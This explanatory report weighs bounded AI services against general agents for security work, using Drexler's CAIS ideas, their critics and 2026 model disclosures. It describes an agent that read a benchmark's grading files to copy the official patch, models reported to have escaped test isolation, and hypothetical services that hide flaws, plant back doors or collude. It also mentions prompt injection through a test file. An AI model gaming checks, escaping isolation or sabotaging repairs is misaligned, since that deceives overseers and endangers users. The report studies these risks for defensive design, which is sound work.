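# Bounded AI services or general AI agents for security work

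## Security tasks, bounded services and general agents

Computer security work consists largely of finding flaws in software, repairing them, watching for intruders and dealing with the ones who get in. AI systems now do a growing share of it. An organisation that wants to use them can give the whole job to one capable AI agent, or it can divide the job among several AI services and limit the tasks, information and system access each one has.

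Defenders choosing between bounded AI services and general agents have to decide whether to trust a system or limit it, because a system that can find and fix flaws in critical software can also exploit them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, for security work. General improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made the model better both at patching flaws and at writing exploits, the inputs or programs that turn a flaw into an attack. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

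Developers have so far handled this mainly by limiting who can use their models. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations got the model first, and since October 2026 security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a general model it had not yet released. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that it rates Critical on its own scale of dangerous abilities and offers only to approved researchers. Figures in PCQuest's *From Firefox to Linux, GPT-6 Cyber shows how AI is changing vulnerability* show that the same research produced both attacks and repairs, with working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and 304 critical findings that OpenAI sent to the kernel's maintainers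 with proposed patches.

Vetting customers determines who may use a model, but not what the model may do inside an approved customer's systems. In OpenAI's controlled tests, according to PCQuest, GPT-6 Cyber stayed away from services outside its assignment in 99.93% of trials without safety instructions and in all trials with them. Those rates are good, but defenders run these systems many times. Carlini and colleagues launched about a thousand runs at a single operating system. Nobody knows whether the rate without instructions would hold in ordinary use, but if it did, a thousand runs would produce roughly one failure, and one failure by a model this capable could cause serious harm.

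### The defensive tasks

*Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) surveys sixteen uses of AI agents, most of them defensive, and adds that an agent with a security-critical task must itself be secure. How hard an agent is to secure depends on its task, because the tasks need very different permissions (rights to read, write or run something).

A flaw-finding task takes a program's code as input and produces a report. Carlini and colleagues put the program and its source code in a container with no connection to the internet or other systems, and told the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this as often as it needed. It finished by reporting either that no bug existed or that it had found one, with steps to reproduce the bug and a proof-of-concept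 exploit. The model needed to read the code and run a copy of the program, but it did not need permission to change the real one.

Somebody then has to judge the report, since maintainers have little time for false or trivial ones. The input is the report plus the code, and the output is a verdict with a severity rating. Carlini and colleagues asked a fresh run of the same model whether each reported bug was real and interesting, then sent the most severe reports to human experts. The experts reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This task is easier than it looks because, as Ciocarlie and colleagues point out, building an exploit is hard but checking that one works is usually easy and unambiguous. However, the checker has to run the exploit, so it has access to a working attack during the check.

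A patch writer uses a confirmed report and the source code to produce a change to the code. It can do this with write access to a copy. The change is then tested to see whether it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Deploying it to the product customers use requires a separate and far more dangerous permission.

An intrusion detection system mostly reads logs, network traffic and records of which program started which, and it produces alerts. It does not need write access, but it may need read access across a whole organisation, including to records of employees' daily activity if it is looking for insider threats.

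Response is the hardest of these tasks to limit. A responder acts on an alert and may cut a machine off from the network, lock an account or repair a running program while the attack is still under way. So it needs write access to live systems, and it works so fast that people have little time to approve each step. Mistakes can also do serious harm. Ciocarlie and colleagues warn that a repair which keeps a program running past an exploited flaw can be worse than a crash, for instance if it lets the attacker bypass an authorisation check.

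### Services, agents and the models underneath them

A *bounded service* is an AI system that delivers a limited result for a set task, using limited resources and time. This definition follows the wording of one on the discussion forum LessWrong, where a service is contrasted with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Report checking easily fits the definition because the system takes in a report, returns a verdict and stops.

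A *general agent* plans and acts over many steps and many kinds of task, choosing its own means. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a practical test for this in cataloguing 30 widely used products. A system had to do most of its task without continuous user input. It also had to break a high-level goal into parts, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls in a row without step-by-step instructions. Finally, it needed write access to a computer with a choice of tools, and the ability to adapt to new and loosely specified tasks. These criteria are not very demanding, and many commercial products meet them.

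The difference between bounded services and general agents is a matter of degree. In the Anthropic experiments, each run of Mythos Preview concentrated on one file and ended with one report, which resembles a bounded service. Within the run, though, the model acted as a general agent, choosing what to read, what to execute and when to attach a debugger.

When several services work together, an *orchestrator* assigns the tasks and passes results from one service to the next. The orchestrator can be an AI model, a person, or a short script that runs the services in a fixed order. How much discretion it has will be important later in this report.

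The services idea comes from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed that general intelligence could take the form of many services, including services that build new ones, with no single agent in charge. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and argued that it was the safer way to organise advanced AI. His examples were mostly separate systems for separate jobs, such as translation or speech recognition. Developers have since moved to *foundation models*, which are trained broadly so that they can be adapted or prompted for many tasks, and most services now use the same few general models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Even specialised security models tend to be general models with extra training. For example, OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber, a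 predecessor of GPT-6 Cyber, from its general model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dividing the work often means giving one model several jobs. In *Security in a Workflow*, Basu and Staron (2026) built a system to find and fix flaws in C code, with four roles: a planner, an analyser, a fixer and a verifier. The planner was an ordinary script that searched the code for suspicious patterns, and a single language model filled the other three roles in each run. A system in which general models fill limited roles is a *role architecture*. This one used openly available models, partly because security practitioners had told the researchers they hesitated to send sensitive source code to a company's hosted model.

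### Three meanings of "narrow"

When people call a component of such a system narrow, they can mean that it has narrow knowledge, which limits what it is able to do; a narrow task, which limits what its operator asks of it; or narrow permissions, which limit what it can access. A component can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others. Security engineers sometimes use "capability" for an access right, but here it always means ability, to keep the first meaning distinct from the third.

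Drexler's favourite example is translation. A translation system only turns text in one language into text in another, but it does this better the more it knows about chemistry, history, sport and human motives, because texts are about those things. Drexler concluded that a developer can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world. This is more worrying in security, because a report checker that runs on a frontier model may only ever answer "real" or "not real", but the same model could also have written the exploit.

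Suppose a company has a small model that can only sort files into harmless and malicious, and runs it on every laptop with administrator rights so that it can delete whatever it flags. The model could not plan an attack or write code, but if it mistakes part of the operating system for malware, it can disable every machine in the company. Its knowledge and task are both narrow, and the danger comes entirely from its permissions. *SHIELDS* (2026), a system in which four AI agents tighten the settings of an operating system, guards against this sort of accident with a fixed filter. Before any agent sees the proposed changes, the filter removes any that concern disk partitions and file systems, since a mistake there could leave a machine unable to start or destroy its data.

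The sealed container in the Anthropic experiments is the reverse case. Mythos Preview has very broad knowledge and could do more or less as it liked inside the container, but its permissions did not extend to the internet or any other machine. The container is designed to let a report out, because the exercise would be pointless without one, and the report contains an exploit. Restricting what an agent can access therefore does not restrict what other people or programs can do with its output.

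### An example: protecting a file parser

A parser is the part of a program that reads raw data and works out its structure. Attackers often target parsers because parsers handle files from strangers, who can choose every byte. Carlini and colleagues had their model rank source files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and code that parses raw data from the internet was a typical 5.

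The model found one such bug in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses to decode video. For one common format, FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos use a handful of slices per frame, but if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536, one of the slices is numbered 65,535. The decoder then treats a block that does not exist as a neighbour, writes outside its proper memory and crashes. Reviewers and automated tests had missed the flaw for sixteen years. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical because they thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

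Suppose a company sells a program that opens customers' files, and wants AI to protect its parser. It could give one general agent access to the code, the tests and the release system, and ask it to keep the parser safe. Or it could set up five bounded services linked by an orchestrator. The table shows one reasonable way to assign permissions.

| Component | May read | May write | May run |
|---|---|---|---|
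| Scanner | Source code | Flaw reports with test files | A copy of the parser, in a sealed container |
| Report checker | One report and its test file, source code | A verdict and severity rating | The test file on a copy of the parser, in a sealed container |
| Patch writer | One confirmed report, source code | A proposed change | The compiler, in a sealed container |
| Tester | The proposed change, source code, private tests | Pass or fail, with reasons | The changed parser, in a sealed container |
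| Deployer | Changes that have passed | The released program | The release tool |
| Orchestrator | Results from every service | Task assignments | The five services |
| Single general agent | Everything above | Everything above | Everything above |

Only the deployer can alter what customers receive, and it writes no code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, uses a similar split in its product for running AI agents on software projects. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in one of its automated jobs shares a single trust domain by default, so an agent that goes wrong could access passwords and contact any machine on the internet. The agent product therefore gives agents read-only access unless the user decides otherwise. An agent that wants to change something files a structured request, and a separate job with its own permissions carries it out. This split does not guarantee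 that anyone reviews the request, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that some configurations merge code changes automatically. Safety in the parser example likewise depends on the checks that run before the deployer.

The "may read" column needs as much care as the others. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent could repair known flaws. For convenience, the researchers let the agent read a directory of build instructions, which also held the information used to grade its work. The agent's first six actions all accessed that directory, where it found the path to the official fix, and its own changes then matched that fix word for word. It needed only read access to the directory, with no special privileges. The researchers now let an agent read only what they have explicitly provided and prevent it from reading the grader's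 files. For the same reason, the patch writer in the table cannot read the tester's private tests. If it could, it might write a change that passes those tests but leaves the flaw in place.

A company could also try to get the same division through instructions alone. Basu and Staron tell their analyser to diagnose the problem without proposing a patch, and their fixer not to redo the whole diagnosis. These limits on the task work only as long as the model follows them. Withholding a permission restricts the model even when it ignores its instructions, provided the permissions are set up correctly.

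## The case for bounded services

Many AI safety researchers once expected progress in AI to end in a single self-improving agent, far more capable than any human. Drexler wrote his 2019 report to question that expectation. People gave two reasons for it: self-improving AI might turn into such an agent almost unavoidably, or the agent might be so valuable that nobody could resist building it. Drexler replied that many separate tools can speed up AI research without any of them improving itself, and that people can get what they want from AI by using services. He also argued that services are easier to keep safe. That argument has five steps:

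1. AI systems are valuable because of the tasks they complete, and no task needs every ability.
2. When developers optimise a system for a bounded task and charge it for the resources it uses, they squeeze out abilities that the task does not need.
3. A component cannot use or pass on information it never had, so limits at its boundaries work even if nobody understands its insides.
4. People can test, replace and cross-check parts whose functions they know.
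5. An operator therefore needs less trust in each service than in a general agent that does the whole job.

These steps come from different chapters of Drexler's report, and he never presented them as a single proof. The report grew out of documents he circulated between 2016 and 2018.

### What a task requires

People value an AI system for what it gets done, such as driving a car, disarming an opponent or proving a theorem. Drexler thought that commercial and military competition would create strong demand for such results, but little demand for an agent with open-ended goals of its own. The company with the file parser, for example, wants fewer exploitable flaws in the program it sells, so it will pay for confirmed reports and working patches. It does not need a scanner that can negotiate contracts or a deployer that understands code.

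The company's needs may outgrow its five services. Next year it may support a new file format or want somebody to check its encryption. Drexler's answer is to make the development process general. No single service needs every ability, but the system as a whole must be able to add new ones, so it includes services that define a new function, build a component for it, test it and upgrade it after use. The company could order a sixth service for encryption and leave the first five as they were.

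Drexler equated the "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services with the "general" in artificial general intelligence. By that definition, services can do anything a general agent can do, but the company cannot use the definition to estimate how much speed or quality it would lose by dividing the work.

Some supporters of specialised models expect specialisation to improve quality. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that no single model can be the best at every task, and compares patching up a generalist model to making a family doctor perform brain surgery. Drexler's safety argument does not depend on this claim, because the company gives up little by choosing services if they are about as good as a general agent.

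### Squeezing out other abilities

A race car cannot carry a busload of people, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Drexler uses this comparison to argue that optimising a system for one job limits what else it can do. Suppose developers adjust an AI system to get the highest possible score on a formula like this:

score = value of the task results − *a* × resources used − *b* × unwanted side effects

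The developers choose the prices *a* and *b*. An ability that never improves the task results adds nothing to the first term, but it takes up space in the model, training time or computation, so it lowers the score. The harder the developers optimise, the more of these abilities disappear. The developers can also set *a* above the real price of computing if they want a leaner system than the market would produce.

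Drexler thinks the common worry that stronger optimisation makes AI more dangerous applies to open-ended objectives with weak limits on resources. When the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and resources are costly, he expects stronger optimisation to make AI safer, because optimised components will have no spare time for anything outside their task.

Developers can also keep an ability out of a component by supplying it from outside. If the patch writer can call a good program analyser throughout its training, it gains little by developing its own. Each call also leaves a record, and an unusual call can be a warning. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but it would be alarming if it used one for synthesising neurotoxins. In the parser example, the company should be alarmed if its patch writer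 requests a tool that maps other companies' networks.

If the company trained a report checker from scratch and penalised size heavily, the checker would probably be unable to plan a fraud or run a power station. But Drexler's examples of missing abilities are remote from the task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, and he accepts that a component's abilities have fuzzy limits. Optimisation also keeps any knowledge that helps with the task, as chemistry helps a translator. A scanner that recognises exploitable flaws needs much of the knowledge that an exploit writer needs. Penalising size would therefore remove many irrelevant abilities from the scanner but leave the ability to write exploits, which defenders fear most.

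### Information that a component never had

Nobody can tell what a large neural network has learned by inspecting its weights, and Drexler thought it unwise to assume this would change. He pointed out that developers can still know what information went into a system. If information is absent from the system's inputs in both training and use, the system can only infer it, and inference has limits. For example, a system that knew all of physics but had never encountered language could not work out the text of a Wikipedia article.

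This limit also applies to what components can pass to each other. The patch writer in the parser example cannot read the tester's private tests, so it cannot pass them to the scanner, even if the two have developed a code that people cannot read. Drexler held that this is true at any level of intelligence.

The company's protection depends on how hard the information is to guess. If the release tool requires a random 128-bit key, there are 2<sup>128</sup> equally likely keys, and intelligence does not help anyone guess the right one. The private tests are much easier to guess. A capable patch writer that has read the report on the FFmpeg flaw can work out that one of the tests probably contains a frame with 65,536 slices.

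The company can also limit what a service retains. A computer system can do a task without keeping anything afterwards, unlike a person, who unavoidably learns from the job. The company can start every run of the report checker from the same stored model and delete the working data at the end. The checker handles a working exploit whenever it confirms a serious report, and these steps keep it from building up a collection of them.

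### Testing and cross-checking

The company can test the report checker on several hundred old reports already known to be true or false, and count its mistakes. If another supplier's checker makes fewer, the company can switch without changing the patch writer. The same function is harder to test inside a general agent. Drexler argues that an agent with its own goals may have an incentive to deceive its testers, so a good result is ambiguous.

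Engineers who build complex systems also ask for competing designs, send them to independent reviewers and hire people to attack them. Drexler wanted AI services to do the same for one another. The company could ask three patch writers for a patch each and give all three patches to critics that score points only for finding faults. Some theorists had argued that this would not work with several general agents, because highly capable agents with the same knowledge and objectives would reach the same conclusions. Drexler agreed that such checks depend on diversity among the systems, and expected separately developed services to provide it.

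### How much less trust

If the company uses one general agent, it has to trust the agent never to misuse or mishandle its permissions, including the permission to change the program customers use.

Now suppose it uses the five services and the patch writer is faulty or sabotaged. The patch writer can put a back door, a hidden way in for attackers, into a proposed change, but customers get the back door only if the tester also passes the change. A bad scanner can overlook a flaw or send in false reports, and a bad report checker can reject a true one. These failures are serious because real flaws stay open, but neither service, nor the patch writer, can change the released program alone. Drexler concluded that a whole system can be more trustworthy than its parts. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* presents this as central to his thinking: many safety properties could come from the system's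 design, with less reliance on *alignment*, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

The deployer is an exception, because it can write to the released program. It doesn't need to exercise judgement, though, so it can be a short conventional script that a programmer reads line by line. Programmers can check the permission settings and the sealed containers in a similar way, although a container is much more complicated than a script. More of what the company has to trust is then ordinary software. Safety engineers often handle a component they don't fully understand by surrounding it with simpler ones they do understand.

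The five steps depend on an unstated assumption that the parts will not work together against their operator. A patch writer and a tester that colluded could get the back door through. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile among diverse components with different information and roles.

### Misuse, and defending first

People can still misuse bounded services. Drexler conceded that AI services are neutral tools and could empower bad actors in ways nobody had yet imagined. In the parser example, an attacker who rents the scanner can run it on another company's product. The attacker needs only a flaw report and an exploit, while the defender needs all five services and also needs customers to install the update.

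Drexler also conceded that comprehensive services would include building agents, which would make it easier to build the self-modifying general agents that his model was supposed to make unnecessary. He saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought somebody would probably build such agents unless others prevented it, because so many people wanted to, and he accepted that badly constrained ones could threaten human existence. He separately warned that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

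Drexler proposed using the services for defence before the dangerous agents arrive. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay about his report, describes the hope that superintelligent anomaly detectors would notice rogue agents causing trouble and superintelligent planners would help people get rid of them. A new agent's advantage would depend on what capabilities everyone else had by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that a superintelligent agent might have "superpowers", including one for hacking. Drexler noted that Bostrom defined these relative to the rest of civilisation, so an agent has the hacking superpower only if it can substantially outdo everyone else combined. If defenders already have superintelligent services, a new agent can be extremely capable and still have no superpower.

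The programme begins with simulated contests in which some AI systems look for ways to attack and others look for defences that would block those attacks by a wide margin. The simulations can assume better methods of attack than anyone expects, while giving the defenders far larger resources, because Drexler thinks a prepared civilisation would have them. Defenders then build and deploy the winning designs while nobody is opposing them. After that, they must keep watch so that they can put an upper limit on the physical harm an untrusted actor could do, and maintain enough protection to stop it.

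The company could run a small version of this. One group of services would produce hostile files and try them on a copy of the parser, while a second group fixed whatever broke. They would repeat this until the first group had found nothing new for a long time. The company would then release the hardened parser before outside attackers had equally good tools.

Mathematical proof could make some of these defences much stronger. Drexler's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, whose developers have proved that its code does what its specification requires. He calls such guarantees unhackable, which is a little too strong, because a proof covers only the properties in the specification and relies on assumptions about the hardware. But a proof can still rule out flaws that testing misses. Automated tests missed the FFmpeg flaw, but a proof that the decoder never writes outside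 its proper memory has to cover every possible file. Anyone attempting that proof could not have completed it, because of the frame that triggers the flaw.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of his essays, Drexler expects advanced models to increasingly produce code and proofs together. People would then need to trust a patch writer much less, because a small conventional program can check the proof and reject a faulty one, however clever or dishonest the patch writer is. People would still have to make sure that the specification describes the right behavior.

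Drexler says that the defensive programme does not depend on solving the problem of aligning general agents. Its AI systems design defences, look for weaknesses and carry out set tasks, while people choose the policies, so no AI system has to be trusted with control of the world. He thinks people have time to choose policies even where individual responses must be faster than any human could manage.

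The programme assumes that defenders will use AI to secure software before attackers can use it to exploit flaws, but events have partly contradicted this. General models that can act as agents already find and exploit flaws, while most software has not been through anything like these contests. The access limits at Anthropic and OpenAI preserve some of the defenders-first order Drexler wanted, as long as attackers have nothing comparable.

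The contests themselves are also dangerous. Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) acknowledges that the best tests would use superintelligent systems to look for military strategies of destruction and power, inside sealed simulators. The programme therefore needs the simulators to stay sealed and the people running it to use the results only for defence. Drexler called his 2019 account an abstract sketch and left open how a society should control the surveillance it requires.

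### General models in limited roles

The report appeared just before large language models changed the field. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler admits that he had no idea how strong and general they would become. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, calls the neglect of foundation models its main problem. The report left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy, although the essay says Drexler may not have intended this.

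In 2023 Drexler proposed an *open agency* model that takes foundation models into account. Such an agency resembles a human organisation in which different people plan, decide and carry out the work. Generative models produce many different proposals, other models criticise and compare them, and people use these criticisms to choose a plan. Agents with schedules and budgets carry it out in small steps, and separate monitors report on the results so that people can revise the plan.

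Drexler argues that this makes several safety problems easier. An agent that pursues its own goal may resist attempts to change it, but a planning model receives its goal in the prompt, and the next prompt can contain a different one. An agent may also keep its plans secret. In an open agency, a plan has to be written down so that others can act on it, and people can reject any plan that is poorly explained. Most proposals are discarded, so a bad one does no harm unless it is selected.

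The company could reorganise its parser work along these lines. Several patch writers would propose repairs, and critics would look for faults in each repair. A release manager would pick one, the deployer would send it to a small group of customers first, and a monitor would watch for crashes. The main additions to the five services are a human decision before release and a check afterwards. Drexler does not recommend the full arrangement for every task, and he accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving a car.

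The open agency model specifies roles but not which systems should fill them. In Drexler's words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one large model could fill every role. This makes the open agency a kind of role architecture, like Basu and Staron's system. Adding a role may take only a new prompt, which is far less work than training a new model.

Role architectures also set a lower standard for alignment. A report checker has to behave acceptably only when given a report, a test file and some source code, whereas a public chatbot has to do so with any user on any subject, including users trying to make it misbehave. When the checker fails, the damage is limited to one wrong verdict. Drexler thinks that AI systems which "usually do approximately what humans intend" can be good enough for such roles.

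*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* goes further and claims that safety does not require guaranteed good behaviour from a superintelligent AI, because people can divide the work among roles and never build a single superintelligent entity. Nor would such a guarantee be enough, because incompetent or malicious people could still build a dangerous superintelligent AI, so the world also needs strong defences. Drexler still considers alignment research extremely important, partly because better alignment makes AI more useful and the defences will need useful AI.

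*Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement to a space programme, whose spacecraft reach the Moon even though nobody understands everything. It concludes that with AI systems, "More trust is justified, yet less is required." The structure reduces how much trust is required. Drexler thinks more trust is justified because developers select models for how well they do their tasks, whereas evolution selected living things for survival, so self-preservation need not be a basic drive in AI. This is an argument about what training tends to produce, and the essay has no measurements of how models behave in their roles.

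If Drexler is right about the structure, defenders can use a strong model without having to trust it, rather than settling for a weaker one. The company could use the most capable model available as its report checker, since the checker's position in the system limits what it can do.

In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler predicts that specialised models will return under the direction of general ones because of cost. The cost of training a model grows roughly with its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training data. The best amount of data also grows with the number of parameters, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the model's size. The computing budget for one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each, giving 10 or 100 times as many parameters in total,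 respectively.

Drexler also sees a safety benefit in this design. Developers could filter most material on dangerous subjects out of the orchestrator's training data and let it call on specialist models when a task requires them. They could then isolate and monitor the specialists that have risky abilities. He admits that new combinations of models would create new risks, and that even an orchestrator with few abilities of its own might direct enormous resources.

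The calculation covers only computing. Drexler notes that somebody also has to choose the specialities, collect the data and coordinate the results, and that this work has held specialisation back. He expected AI assistance to remove this obstacle, but it has not yet done so for most of the AI agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued.

### What survives the change

The later version builds on a point Drexler had already accepted in 2019, that a system with a bounded task can have broad knowledge. He left open how many tasks besides translation would work this way. The two versions differ in how much of the argument depends on bounding the task. The table compares the two versions for the parser.

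| Step in the argument | A specialised model in each service | One general model in every role |
|---|---|---|
| No task needs every ability | Each service has roughly the abilities its task needs | Still true of the tasks, but every service has all the abilities anyway |
| Optimising under costs squeezes out other abilities | Removes remote abilities, but leaves those close to the task | Dropped as a claim about abilities; each job still has limits on time and budget |
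| A component cannot use information it never had | Holds for both training data and the inputs to each run | Holds for keys, private tests and other inputs that the company withholds, but not for anything in the model's training data |
| People can test, replace and cross-check the parts | Separately built models can check one another | People can still test each role, but the checkers may make the same mistakes |
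| Each part needs less trust | Rests on all of the above, and on permissions | Rests mostly on permissions, withheld inputs and cross-checks |

The limits on time and budget still matter because an agent with an open-ended goal might find it useful to acquire more resources or avoid being shut down, whatever the goal is. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to do either, because doing the task well includes finishing on time and using as few resources as possible. But these limits don't change the model's abilities. If an attacker hides instructions in a test file and the report checker follows them, the attacker can use those abilities within whatever permissions the checker has.

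The company therefore has to set its permissions correctly and keep its checks independent. It can use one model family for the patch writer and another for the tester, but it has few strong families to choose from.

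## The case for general agents

The company could avoid most of this arranging by giving the whole parser to one general agent. The company would not have to design hand-offs, and the model that found a flaw would also write the repair. Most writers who expect general agents to do better work than divided systems do not consider those agents safe, but they think companies and armies will use whatever works best.

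### Acting and advising

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues against a proposal to build AI systems that give advice but leave every action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had offered Google Maps as the model for such a "tool". Tools and agents both work out which action would score best, but a tool displays that action while an agent carries it out.

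Gwern thinks people will choose agents because they want results. A driver, for example, wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a substitute. People who stay involved also become less useful as AI improves. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

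Gwern also argues that agents will think better than tools. An agent can always decide to do nothing but give advice, and then it performs just as a tool would. It follows that:

best result if the system may act ≥ best result if it may only advise

The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. It does not show how often acting helps, but most of the essay lists cases where it does. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to process a hard one. During training, it can choose which examples to train on next or request new ones.

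Suppose one of the last 1,000 versions of the parser introduced a flaw. A system that only receives test results for randomly chosen versions may need hundreds of results to find it. A system that picks its own tests can try the middle version, rule out half the list and repeat, which takes about ten tests. Gwern cites a similar theoretical result for a simple problem. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε if they are picked at random, and to log(1/ε) if it chooses them itself.

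A system that learns only from records of experts' work can also fail badly in unusual situations, because experts avoid disastrous mistakes and their records contain few disasters. This matters in security because attackers look for unusual situations. Gwern gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that also learned from its own experience. It learned to play Go at a professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the human games it had learned from.

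These are good arguments against a system that only advises, but a bounded service can do most of what Gwern describes. The scanner in the parser example chooses which code to read, writes its own test files and runs them on a copy of the parser. Drexler did not object to this. In one chapter of his report, he argues that end-to-end reinforcement learning, which trains a whole system by rewarding its final results, is compatible with services because each trained system still has a bounded scope.

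The inequality also doesn't show which actions the company should allow. Letting the scanner run the parser helps it find flaws, but letting it change the released program doesn't, so the company loses nothing by withholding that permission. And an agent learns when not to act partly by making mistakes, which do much less harm in a sealed container than on customers' machines.

### Work that does not divide cleanly

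In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to AI services in general, including those that act. He argues that developers will find it hard to make powerful services safe, or to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example of a task that is hard to divide is the essay he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time, and he kept revising that impression as he wrote. It drew on conversations, reading and broad background knowledge. He did not see how one service could have that understanding while another did the writing.

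Repairing the FFmpeg flaw raises the same difficulty. The scanner might report that a frame with 65,536 slices crashes the decoder. A patch writer that relied on the report could make the decoder reject frames with exactly that many slices, which would stop the scanner's test file from causing a crash. But a frame with 65,537 slices also contains a slice numbered 65,535, and it would still get through. The underlying fault is that the number 65,535 has two meanings, and a model that had traced the crash itself would be more likely to know that.

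Ngo accepts that a general system may well have modules, but objects to requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. Developers were already getting better results by training whole systems at once and letting them form their own internal representations. He adds that the services model cannot simply drop this requirement. If a service need not have a known task, each lobe of the human brain counts as a service, and we can no longer infer anything about a system's safety from its being a collection of services.

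Bounded services suit security work better than they suit essay writing. Maintainers want to read reports and patches before accepting them, so someone has to explain the results in terms people understand, whichever design the company uses. The patch writer can also find the double meaning by reading the source code. But the division makes the patch writer repeat work the scanner has already done, and only measurement can show how much effort this adds.

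Ngo's doubts about the orchestrator are harder to answer. He accepts that training can make many services bounded and short-sighted. But a service that combines the others to perform arbitrary new tasks would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. The company avoids this problem as long as its five services always run in the same order, because a short script can direct them. A script would not be enough if the company wanted an orchestrator to keep all its products secure. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the orchestrator itself out of bounded services, in which case the two would again be arguing about how well a divided system performs.

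### One expensive model, many cheap uses

Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, a single system that has them all may be more efficient. The scanner, report checker, patch writer and tester, for example, all have to understand the same code.

Matthew Barnett's essay on updating Drexler's CAIS model illustrates the saving with invented numbers. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to train a system from scratch for each task, but $999 billion to train one general model and another $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Five separately trained services would cost $5 trillion, while five adapted ones would cost $1.004 trillion. Automation would also spread much faster, since each task after the first would cost only $1 billion more.

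Barnett concluded that only a few companies could afford to train the best general models, and that most important AI systems would descend from those models. A defect in one of them could appear throughout the economy, although he thought development by so few companies might also be easier to control. He still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. Developers would adapt a model to a job and then compress it as far as they could. A small model might be good enough for translation, but a chief executive's job might need the most general model available.

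This argument is decisive against training five models from scratch, and developers have since taken the approach Barnett described. But it supports using one agent much less strongly, because giving a single rented model several separate roles saves just as much and still keeps the work divided.

### Soares's dilemma

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, presented Drexler with a sharper version of Ngo's dilemma. Soares argued that if developers split a system into services, the services may fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful and so be unable to do the job. If they do capture it, he argued, one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem. The table applies both possibilities to the parser.

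| Service | If its model is weak | If its model is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Misses subtle flaws | Could find a flaw and leave it out of the report |
| Report checker | Rejects true reports that it cannot follow | Could dismiss a true report on purpose |
| Patch writer | Repairs the symptom and leaves the cause | Could hide a back door in the repair |
| Tester | Passes bad repairs | Could pass a back door that it recognised |
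| Deployer | Works well as an ordinary script | Has no use for a strong model |

A weak scanner would probably have missed the FFmpeg flaw, as human reviewers and automated tests did. Soares is therefore right that the company needs a strong model, at least for the scanner, and that a model that strong can also write exploits.

Giving the model a modest role may not make it behave modestly either. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, even if the developers want a docile tool.

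However, Drexler meant his cross-checks for highly intelligent services too, and a dishonest patch writer would still have to get past the tester. A dishonest scanner is harder to catch, because the other services receive no report of a flaw it omits. The company could run a second scanner from another model family and compare the two lists, but this would reveal only the omitted flaws that the second scanner can find.

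The company also needs the container to keep the scanner isolated. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports OpenAI's disclosure that its models bypassed isolation controls and reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. As long as it stays isolated, a strong scanner is much less dangerous than an equally capable general agent that can change the released program. Soares has a good argument that dividing the work does not solve the alignment problem, but a company that uses a single agent has the same problem and gives that agent more ways to do harm.

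### Attacks that cross boundaries

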